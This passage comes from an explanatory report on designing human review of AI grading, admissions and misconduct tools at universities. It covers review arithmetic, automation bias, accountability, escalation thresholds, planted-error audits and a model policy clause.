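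The reasons for the disagreements matter more than their number. The two assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but deducted too many marks for it, or had required steps that the course allowed students to skip. The model was therefore useful for finding errors, and the assistants were better at judging how much each one mattered. An assistant who grades an answer and then reads the model's list of possible errors can use both strengths, which are lost if the assistant only confirms the model's grade.

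The study covered one question and an older model, so the percentages will differ elsewhere. But the same division of labor worked in the Princeton feedback experiment, where assistants graded first and the AI's draft comments then led some of them to notice errors.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Reviewers can correct a system's errors, but they can also change results that were right. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors, which is 20. They also wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct results, which is 19, so 49 errors remain, one fewer than before the review.

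The university's records would show 39 overrides, but not that almost half of them had changed a right answer to a wrong one. The count alone would be reassuring, because it would suggest that reviewers were paying attention and willing to disagree. A university that counts overrides without checking them can't tell whether its reviewers are improving decisions.

In general, let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Review lowers the number of errors only if

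ec > (1 − e)w, or equivalently c/w > (1 − e)/e.

When the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, (1 − e)/e is 19, so reviewers help only if they are more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. In the example they are 20 times as likely, so they help only slightly. The table shows how the same reviewers would do with a worse system and a better one.

| Machine errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left | Effect of review |
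|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 | 64 fewer |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 | 1 fewer |
| 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 | about 12 more |

Reviewers who greatly improve a bad system's decisions do harm when the system is good, so a university that introduced human review when its software was poor shouldn't assume that review still helps after several upgrades. c and w would probably also change as the software improved. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, which lowers c, but they may also make fewer unnecessary changes, which lowers w.

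Automation bias similarly has two effects. A reviewer who accepts everything corrects no errors and introduces none, so the results are as good as the machine's. She wastes time but does no direct harm, unless she would have made better decisions without the machine. A reviewer who often disagrees for poor reasons is more dangerous, because she can make the results worse.

The formula weights every error equally, but universities shouldn't, because wrongly finding that a student cheated is usually worse than wrongly clearing one who did. The case for review is stronger when the errors it corrects are much worse than the errors it adds. Suppose reviewers can only overturn findings against students. Every error they add will then be a guilty student cleared, and a university may accept 19 of those to clear 20 innocent students.

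### False comfort and misplaced blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from several countries and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. It also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because promising a human check overcomes objections that would otherwise stop the purchase.

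Green's first criticism has plenty of support, although a few designs, such as having people make their own judgment first, do better than others. The second is harder to prove, because showing that a promise of oversight led an agency to buy a bad system would require knowing what the agency would have done without the promise. But this could plausibly happen at a university. A committee that doubts whether a model can score essays fairly may approve it after hearing that admissions staff make every final decision, without asking how often staff would notice a bad score.

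Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that by the time a human reviews an AI system's output, other people have already chosen the system's objectives, data and limits. The reviewer can reject a result but can't change the system that produced it. Santoro considers the idea that a human in the loop preserves accountability to be the most persistent myth in AI governance.

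The reviewer may still take the blame for a decision she had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

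Suppose the tool that dropped Ines's second algebra result did the same to 300 other applicants, and eight officers signed those decisions. An inquiry that looks at one file at a time will find that each officer failed to open the transcript, which will make each of them look careless. It may never examine why nobody tested the tool on repeated courses before the university bought it, or who decided that officers should have six minutes for each file.

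Critics also make a seemingly opposite complaint, that nobody gets the blame. *Who, Me?* (2026), an opinion piece in The EDU Ledger, argues that AI lets institutions pass blame along a complex workflow, even when humans remain in the loop. Smith (2026), in *AI has moved into universities’ engine room*, gives the example of a plagiarism detector that produces a false match. The fault could lie with the supplier, with the central team that set the threshold, or with the academic whom the university told to use her judgment while pressing her to be consistent. Smith also says that most universities don't have a reliable map of the AI they use, which makes it difficult even to list who might be responsible.

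Both complaints can be true of the same case, when the requirement produces a person to blame but nobody who can put things right. The university reprimands the officer who signed the decision. Ines wants someone to fix the tool, but the officer can't, the admissions office refers her to the technology department, and that department refers her to the supplier.

In *Universities should not be adopting AI to automate their own absurdities*, Bhardwaj (2026) predicts that AI will bring more policies, forms, trackers and oversight roles, and that much of the work will fall on already overworked faculty. This is an opinion, and universities might also use AI to remove some paperwork. But a lecturer who must certify a model's marks without having had a say in choosing the model or setting its threshold has responsibility without authority over the system.

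Defenders can fairly answer that these are faults of a bad requirement, since a rule can give reviewers real authority and also hold the people who chose the system responsible for how it performs. Removing the reviewer would take away the one person who might have opened Ines's transcript, without making the supplier or the purchasing committee any more accountable.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. At a university, a faculty senate could take the public's role. The committee that doubted the essay model would then need to see how often admissions staff caught wrong scores in a trial. Few universities could produce such evidence today, so the proposal would stop or delay many of their current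 uses of AI. It would also be fair to ask for the error rate of the human process that AI would replace, since a university might otherwise reject a system that makes fewer errors.

### The cost of review, and what else the time could buy

Human review can use up much of the time AI was supposed to save. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) cites an estimate that grading and feedback take 40% of teaching time. Most of that time remains if the lecturer still reads every essay. Review also delays decisions. If an office takes three weeks to check 1,000 results and changes only a few, all 1,000 people still have to wait.

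At six minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 cases in the earlier example takes 100 hours and removes one error overall. If the university could identify 200 cases that contain 30 of the 50 errors and review only those, the same reviewers would correct 12 errors and introduce about 3. That would leave about 41 errors after 20 hours of work, compared with 49 after 100 hours. The reviewers do better because errors are more common in the cases they see, which makes the condition for useful review much easier to meet.

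Those 200 cases are hard to find. One method is to check results near a grade boundary. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested an AI agent on handwritten university exams. The agent's total scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the human scores, but they were 0.68 marks too high on average, even with detailed rubrics. The bias appeared again in a second session a week later. A high correlation doesn't rule out this bias, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The study concludes that the agent can assist instructors but shouldn't replace them for students close to a grade boundary, where two-thirds of a mark can change the grade.

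Checking only scores near boundaries takes little time and focuses review where small errors matter most, but it will miss large errors elsewhere. If the agent fails to read a page and gives 45 to a student who deserves 75, nobody will check her score unless it happens to fall near a boundary.

Comparing two scores is a better way to find large errors. Olivos and colleagues had instructors grade 70 handwritten sociology exams and used GPT-4o models as a "second grader". They ran each version of the grading 100 times and averaged the scores. They suggest that an instructor recheck any exam where the gap between the human and AI scores falls outside the range expected to contain 95% of gaps. The comparison is useful because human graders are inconsistent too, for example after marking for a long time without a break.

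But the 95% range widens when the two graders agree less, so it always flags roughly 5% of the exams, or three or four out of 70, however well they agree. A fixed limit, such as Virginia Tech's two points, sends more cases to a person when agreement gets worse, which is when people most need to look. The method also saves no grading time, because a person still grades every exam first.

Audits, appeals and better systems compete with review for the same hours. The following comparison uses invented numbers throughout.

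| Use of time | How it works | Hours | Errors left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Six minutes for each of 1,000 cases | 100 | 49 |
| Review selectively | Six minutes for each of 200 cases that contain 30 errors | 20 | about 41 |
| Hear appeals | 50 people appeal, 10 of them with wrong results; an hour for each appeal corrects 8 errors and introduces about 1 | 50 | about 43 |
| Audit and repair | Half an hour for each of 200 random cases reveals a fault that causes 30 of the errors; staff fix it and rerun the cases | 100, plus the repair | about 20 |

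The audit does best only because 30 of the errors have the same cause. A transcript tool that drops repeated courses has that kind of fault, and correcting it also helps every later applicant. If the 50 errors had 50 different causes, the audit would find about 10 of them and reveal no general fault to repair. Audits also need repeating, because after the version changes that Sunkavalli measured, last year's audit would be a poor guide to this year's marks.

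Appeals work best when the person affected can see the mistake. In the Greek experiment, teachers deferred to AI most when its score was too harsh, and students have a reason to appeal those errors. Appeals could therefore correct some marking errors that reviewers miss. They don't correct marks that are too generous, since no student will complain about those, and they favor students who have the confidence and time to complain. They are almost useless to rejected applicants, who rarely see their scores.

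Unlike these alternatives, review before a decision can correct an error before it affects the individual. An audit may improve the system a month after an applicant is rejected, and her appeal may succeed after another student has taken her place. When a decision is hard to reverse, a university has good reason to prefer review beforehand, even if it corrects fewer errors per hour of work. If the university can change a mark within a week, quick appeals and regular audits may protect students more than having a lecturer confirm every result.

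The cost objection is therefore strongest against reviewing every case briefly. Reviewers could instead spend the 100 hours on the 200 riskiest cases. Half an hour on each would be long enough to open the transcript and read the letters. If the extra time raised the share of errors they corrected from 40% to 80%, they would correct 24 of the 30 errors in those cases. With the same rate of wrong changes, about 29 errors would be left, compared with 50 before any review and 49 after six minutes on each file.

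## Putting a human-review rule into practice

A university can direct its reviewers to the riskiest cases only if it knows which AI systems it uses, what each one influences and who will review the results. Policies often leave these details to local offices. The State University of New York (SUNY) approved a systemwide AI policy on April 30, 2026, and recognized in its resolution that campuses may need to tailor the policy to their own uses and risks (*Minutes BoT April 30 2026*, 2026). EdTech (2026) reports that campuses must apply greater oversight to higher-risk systems. Each campus still has to decide what that oversight consists of, which involves ten steps.

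| Step | Choice to make | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the systems | Whether to list products or the decisions they influence | The university learns about a system from an appeal |
| 2. Sort uses by consequence | Which uses need a person in every case | Almost every use lands in the same tier |
| 3. Name the accountable person | Who can switch the system off | The named person doesn't know how often it is wrong |
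| 4. Fix the order of judgment | Whether the person or the AI goes first | First judgments take seconds, then move to match the AI's |
| 5. Set escalation thresholds | How much disagreement sends a case to someone else | No cases reach the second person, or too many to read |
| 6. Record reasons and overrides | What a reviewer must write when she agrees | The same sentence appears in file after file |
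| 7. Tell those affected | How specific the notice is | Students guess from the tone of their feedback |
| 8. Provide an appeal | What the new reviewer sees first | Appeal letters repeat the original wording |
| 9. Audit | What to compare the results with | The report counts overrides but not errors |
| 10. Reapprove after changes | Which changes end the old approval | Staff discover a new feature when it appears on screen |

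### Listing the systems and naming their owners

Vendors are a sensible place to start the list. Whitfield reports in *ECU gears up for ongoing AI policing* that East Carolina University's chief information officer told trustees the university would first work with its vendors to identify how they use AI. This should find AI features in software the university already owns, but not a chatbot that a panel member uses through a personal account. Someone should also ask staff what they looked at when making a few recent decisions.

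Working backwards from decisions also shows what each system influences. The tool that read Ines Duarte's transcript would probably appear in a list of products as data entry. An investigator who started from the decision to put her on the waiting list would find that the tool's output went into the prediction the admissions officer saw, so an error by the tool could stop an applicant from getting a place.

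The list should record what each system can do without a person. In the newsletter On EdTech, Phil Hill criticizes SUNY's policy for defining an AI system as one that formulates options. That definition fits a tool that proposes a mark, but not an agent that enters the mark and emails the student. He also objects that the policy doesn't distinguish between reviewing each output before it takes effect and supervising a system that is already running. United States University addresses agents more directly by requiring explicit approval for each kind of action an agent may take.

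United States University also assigns risk levels to uses of AI rather than to products, so the same software can have different levels in two courses. The criteria include scale and reversibility. But any use of identifiable student data counts as at least high impact unless the AI committee documents otherwise, and high-impact uses need the committee's full review. The committee will have less time to review an admissions model if it has to give an advising alert the same review.

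For admissions, *Addressing Non-Generative AI Tools Used On Campus*, a chapter of a 2025 SUNY guide, recommends that policies define when human review is mandatory and name the people or committees responsible for each tool. Policies should also set out applicants' rights and give them accessible ways to request an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal. The list is a good one, but each campus has to supply the specifics. An admissions officer could apply the rule "human review is mandatory before any rejection", but "human review is mandatory where appropriate" would still leave the officer to decide when review is required.

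Lander University's provisional policy divides responsibility by level. Frontline staff and faculty must use their own judgment about individuals. Chairs, directors and deans must make sure that unit-level decisions involving AI analysis are properly deliberated and documented, and senior leaders must base strategic decisions on verified analysis. The trustees should expect that someone accountable has validated any AI-assisted analysis they receive.

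This prevents a president from blaming an analyst for a forecast that nobody checked. However, the explicit duty to document applies only to the middle level, so an officer who rejects an applicant may leave no record. The four levels also assign responsibility for decisions but not for the systems themselves. If the transcript tool drops repeated courses, one person needs the authority to stop the tool that day. United States University assigns each use a business or academic owner, who is responsible for human oversight, training, monitoring, incidents and retirement. A university could combine Lander's levels with an owner for each system.

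Reviewers also need training. The University of Arkansas System's policy requires any campus that uses AI or automated decision tools to develop a training program for all employees on the proper use of these tools in deciding outcomes. Training everyone reaches the people who use AI without permission, but a course general enough for both groundskeepers and admissions officers will teach the officers little about transcripts. They would learn more from practicing on old files that contain known errors.

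### Why the person should usually judge first

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a three-stage design that researchers who study advice often use. A person makes an initial judgment, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. In marking, a lecturer would read the essay, enter a mark of 68, see the model's 62 and decide whether to change her mark.

This order protects her first mark from anchoring and automation bias. It also changes her incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. If she behaves rationally and trusts the AI, she accepts its answer when

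P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β).

Here P(AI) and P(H) are the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of working out an answer, and γ + β is how much more the person values being right than being wrong. Suppose a lecturer is right 90% of the time and the effort of marking an essay equals a fifth of γ + β. She will then accept the AI's mark if she thinks it is right at least 70% of the time. So she may rely on an AI that is less accurate than she is, even if she is neither lazy nor mistaken about its accuracy.

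*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions. Universities are unlikely to pay lecturers for disagreeing with software, and a bonus might encourage lecturers to disagree without good reason. It is simpler to have the lecturer mark each essay before she sees the AI's mark, because copying it saves her no work once she has marked the essay herself. She could still enter a quick 60 for every essay and then adopt the AI's mark, but the university could see that pattern by comparing her first and final marks.

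Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output isn't worth the extra work when an answer is much quicker to check than to produce, as with grades extracted from a transcript. It is also unnecessary when the AI only suggests comments after the lecturer has settled the mark, or when staff can quickly correct a mistake, such as a reminder about a form that the student has already sent.

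Grading project reports is a harder case, because lecturers change their standards as they see more of the class's work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoGrader*, built a system in which a language model first gives each report reference scores and comments, which help the instructor choose benchmark reports. The model then compares every report with the benchmarks, and the instructor reviews the results. Chen and colleagues found that this improved efficiency and consistency. But instructors who all lean towards the same model's scores will also look consistent. An instructor could reduce the model's influence by marking five or six reports herself before seeing any scores, then using those as the benchmarks.

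When the AI acts as a second marker, it shouldn't see the first mark either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this by giving language models a random earlier score, always below the passing threshold, along with the work to be graded. It concludes that earlier scores compromise the models' independence. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) recommends grading each submission in a separate session, because a model's earlier grading can bias its later grading. A lecturer who pastes 300 essays into one chat may therefore get a different mark for the last essay than if she had pasted it first.

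### Which cases should go to a second person

An escalation threshold saves time only if the cases it selects contain more errors than the rest. Comparing several models' marks is an easy way to select cases. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this method on four kinds of physics work.

Up to five models marked each answer, and the average of their marks became the machine mark. The researchers ranked the answers by how widely the models' marks differed. They then calculated how much of the total error a department would remove if people correctly marked the answers with the widest differences.

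Sending the answers with the widest disagreement to a person worked very well for 1,151 school and textbook questions, most worth one or two marks. The 20% of answers with the widest disagreement contained 59% of the error, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20%. Removing them lowered the average error on the answers left to the machines from 12.7% of the available marks to 6.5%. Sending only the 5% with the widest disagreement to a person would still have covered 19% of the error.

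| Type of work | Correlation between the models' disagreement and their error |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 0.40 |
| Scientific plots | 0.13 |
| Short essays | −0.28 |

When a question has one right answer and two models give a response different marks, at least one of them is wrong. Two markers can give an essay a 62 and a 66 without either making a mistake, so disagreement is a much weaker sign of error. Yeadon and colleagues found that sending work to a human when the models disagreed did no better than random sampling for plots, and did worse for essays. They conclude that graded or holistic work needs full human marking or moderation afterwards.

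Escalation failed on both the essays and the plots. Unreliable human marks might explain the essay result, since the five human markers barely agreed on which scripts were better (their average rank correlation was 0.054), but people marked the plots quite consistently. A department therefore can't assume that the method will work just because its own markers agree with each other.

The 59% is probably optimistic because it assumes that people make no mistakes on the answers they receive. Also, an older language model, GPT-3.5, wrote the answers to the school and textbook questions, and students may make different errors.

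The method also misses errors that all the models share. On 13 of the school and textbook questions, every model gave full marks to an answer that the human markers gave zero, often because it contained a plausible but wrong number. On nine others, every model gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. The models agreed completely in these 22 cases, so no disagreement threshold would send those answers to a person. A department that escalates disputed answers should also check a random sample of the undisputed ones.

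Mistakes in the answer key are especially dangerous. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models deliberately wrong solutions, the average error rose to 31.6% of the available marks, and in five cases all the models gave zero to a fully correct answer. Reviewers may therefore prevent more errors by checking the key for ten minutes than by reviewing marks for hours.

A threshold also has to fit the staff available. A university copying Virginia Tech's two-point rule should first estimate how many essays will need another reader. If 90 of 300 essays go to a reader who has time for 30, she will rush them or the office will quietly raise the threshold.

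### What a two-minute review can contain

Suppose a lecturer has 300 essays of 2,000 words each to mark. At 15 minutes an essay, marking them takes 75 hours. After buying a system that proposes marks and comments, the university allows the lecturer two minutes per essay to review them, or 10 hours in total.

At 250 words a minute, the lecturer needs eight minutes to read one essay, so in two minutes she could read a quarter of it if she did nothing else. Realistically, she can check that the system received the whole file, that the comments concern the right essay and that they don't contradict the mark, and perhaps read one paragraph. These checks are useful, but she can't judge from them whether the argument deserves a 62 or a 68.

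The university could accurately call this an output check, but it couldn't claim that an academic had marked the essays. If its regulations promise every student an academic's judgment, it can't save most of the 65 hours it hoped to. It could instead use the 10 hours to have the lecturer fully mark 40 essays chosen at random. That would give a good estimate of how well the system marks, though the other 260 students would have only a machine's mark.

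The university can plant errors to measure how well the short review catches them. It takes 300 of last year's essays, with marks that at least two examiners agreed on, and attaches a proposed mark and comments to each. It makes 50 of the proposals wrong. In 10 of these, the system appears to have missed a page, and in the other 40 the mark is ten points too high or too low. Reviewers know that some proposals are wrong, but not which ones.

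Suppose the reviewers catch 20 of the 50 errors, a catch rate of 40%. They find nine of the 10 missing pages but only 11 of the 40 wrong marks. The review is then a good check on files but a poor check on marks, as one would expect when it takes two minutes. The university should also count how many of the 250 correct proposals the reviewers changed.

With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 28% to 54%. It is probably lower in ordinary work, because reviewers know they are taking a test and one proposal in six is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work on "reliance drills" for monitoring how much people depend on AI, and a planted-error test could serve as one. Using old essays keeps the false marks away from current students.

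### What an override rate can and can't show

A planted-error test takes staff time, so a university may prefer to count how often reviewers override the system. That count takes almost no work to collect, but it is nearly impossible to interpret on its own. In this invented example, two offices each review 1,000 outputs and override the system only when justified.

| | Good system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
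|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 0 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |

A director who saw only the 2% override rate could not tell the two offices apart. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because many of the overrides may be mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and an override rate can't distinguish between them.

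The count of correct overrides can be combined with the catch rate to estimate how many errors reviewers missed. If reviewers correctly override 12 of the 300 proposed marks in this year's essays, and their catch rate is 40%, there were probably about 30 wrong marks (12 ÷ 0.4), of which about 18 went through. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, so the true number may well be higher.

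If reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's output, the university can also look at the cases where the AI disagreed with them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes. A reviewer who was right at first may keep her answer or wrongly give it up, and one who was wrong may accept the AI's correction or wrongly reject it. When the first judgment and the AI's advice agree, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI. If reviewers always see the AI's output first, the university has no initial judgments and can't sort any cases this way.

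Setting a target for overrides would make the figures worse. A reviewer who needs three more by Friday will find three marks to change.

### Reasons, notices and appeals

The SUNY guide recommends documenting admissions decisions, particularly when people override the AI. But if only overrides need a written explanation, an officer can avoid writing one by agreeing with the AI. It is better to require one sentence for every decision, based on something in the original file. "Failed algebra, then passed with a high grade" shows that the officer opened the transcript, unlike "I agree with the recommendation."

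People handling an appeal or audit also need to know which system produced the output. United States University's records must name the reviewer and allow someone to reconstruct the system, its version and its data sources. If a supplier replaces the model in June, an investigator in September can still find out which version generated a student's proposed mark.

A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised instructors who use AI for evaluation, grading or feedback to be transparent about how they use it, according to Higher Ed Dive's *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*. The committee found that students notice when instructors use AI but restrict students' use of it, and see a double standard. A notice such as "Dr. Patel marked your essay, then compared her mark with one from an AI system" tells a student how her essay was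 marked and whom to ask about it, which a handbook line saying that staff "may use AI" would not.

For AI-assisted grades, the SUNY guide recommends a formal appeal process with manual re-evaluation, timelines and a named contact. The reviewer should be new to the case and should read the essay before seeing either earlier mark. Otherwise the AI's 62 may influence the appeal too, even though that reviewer never used the system. A university should also check which students appeal. If a fifth of appeals succeed but hardly any first-year students appeal, the process is probably missing many errors in first-year marks.

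### When an update needs new approval

Poudyal proposes in Internet Policy Review that universities renew their academic approval of a system when an update changes its educational purpose, its influence on assessment or the arrangements for human oversight.

The first is a move from feedback to grading, as in his example of the lecturer who clicks "Confirm". The second is a change in the system's role in misconduct decisions, such as a lower detector threshold that puts more students under investigation. The third is later human intervention. For example, if a lecturer used to approve marks before students saw them and now checks them a week after release, a mark takes effect even if she does nothing.

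In Poudyal's proposal, the academic officials with authority over assessment decide whether the old approval still applies. Technical and procurement staff supply most of the evidence about what changed, and students can help identify harm that others missed. Academic officials are the right people to decide, because an engineer can confirm that a new version scores better on the supplier's tests but not that the mark still fairly reflects a student's learning.

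An update may also change the marks a system gives without changing what the system is used for. Sunkavalli, who found large shifts between versions of the same models, recommends regularly scoring a fixed set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study. A department could run that test before every exam period at very little cost, though it would need a larger set to catch small shifts. Adjusting a model's scores to match human marks can also remove some of the error, and Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to achieve most of that correction. Those essays should come from the department's own university, because the results of Corsi and colleagues varied so much between universities.

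Reapproval works only if the university knows an update is coming. United States University requires a review before staff enable a vendor update that introduces AI or changes how it uses data. With hosted software, the vendor may install the update itself, so the contract should require advance notice and, where possible, let the university keep the old version until the end of term.

Some models become unavailable altogether. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider cut off access to one of the versions under test. In *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, McIntosh describes how Anthropic released its Fable model on a Tuesday in June and had to take it offline by Friday, after the US government suspended access for foreign nationals. McIntosh argues that committees need regular updates on such developments, not an annual survey. Committees also need a fallback,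 because if a marking model becomes unavailable after 180 of 300 essays, someone has to spend 30 hours marking the other 120.

### A model clause

A university could adapt the following clause, changing the list of decisions to suit its own work.

> Before the university rejects an applicant, sets a final mark or finds that a student broke the rules, a named person with authority to decide either way must examine the original material and record a provisional judgment. That person may see an AI system's score, recommendation or summary only after doing so, unless the academic board has approved a different order for that use. The person must give a reason drawn from the original material, whether or not they agree with the system's output. The university must tell the person affected what the system contributed. On appeal, someone who took no part in the decision must judge the original material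 afresh. At least once a year, the system's owner must measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch, and must suspend the system if they catch fewer than the board requires. Approval lapses if the system's purpose, its results or the point at which a person intervenes changes materially.

| Phrase | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Before the university rejects … sets … or finds" | It lists actions, because a broad term such as "assessment" invites arguments about whether a proposed mark counts |
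| "a named person" | A committee can still decide, but one member must answer for having read the file |
| "authority to decide either way" | An officer who can reject alone but needs a signature to admit doesn't have it |
| "examine the original material" | Reading the AI's account of an essay or transcript isn't enough |
| "record a provisional judgment" | The record shows what the person thought first, and she can still change her mind if the AI finds something she missed |
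| "Only then may that person see" | The software can enforce this by hiding its output until she has entered her judgment |
| "unless the academic board has approved a different order" | Some checks are quicker with the output in view, but the office that wants to save time shouldn't grant its own exception |
| "whether or not they agree" | Agreeing and disagreeing take the same amount of writing |
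| "what the system contributed" | A general notice that the university uses AI doesn't satisfy this |
| "someone who took no part in the decision" | This excludes the first reviewer and anyone who advised her |
| "how many wrong outputs reviewers catch" | The owner has to plant errors or re-mark a sample, since counting overrides won't produce this figure |
| "suspend the system" | If the board requires 80%, the reviewers who caught 40% can't carry on as before |
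| "Approval lapses" | Whoever wants to keep using the changed system has to make the case for it |
| "changes materially" | The board should attach a number, such as an average shift of two marks on a fixed set of essays |

Under the clause, the lecturer with 300 essays could not finish in 10 hours, because the essays are the original material and she has to read them. The academic board could approve a different order for short physics questions, where checking disputed answers and a random sample would save a lot of time. If a university can't apply the clause to every decision on its list, it should shorten the list and tell students which decisions it has removed. Keeping the full list and allowing two minutes for each case would mislead students into believing that someone had read their work.
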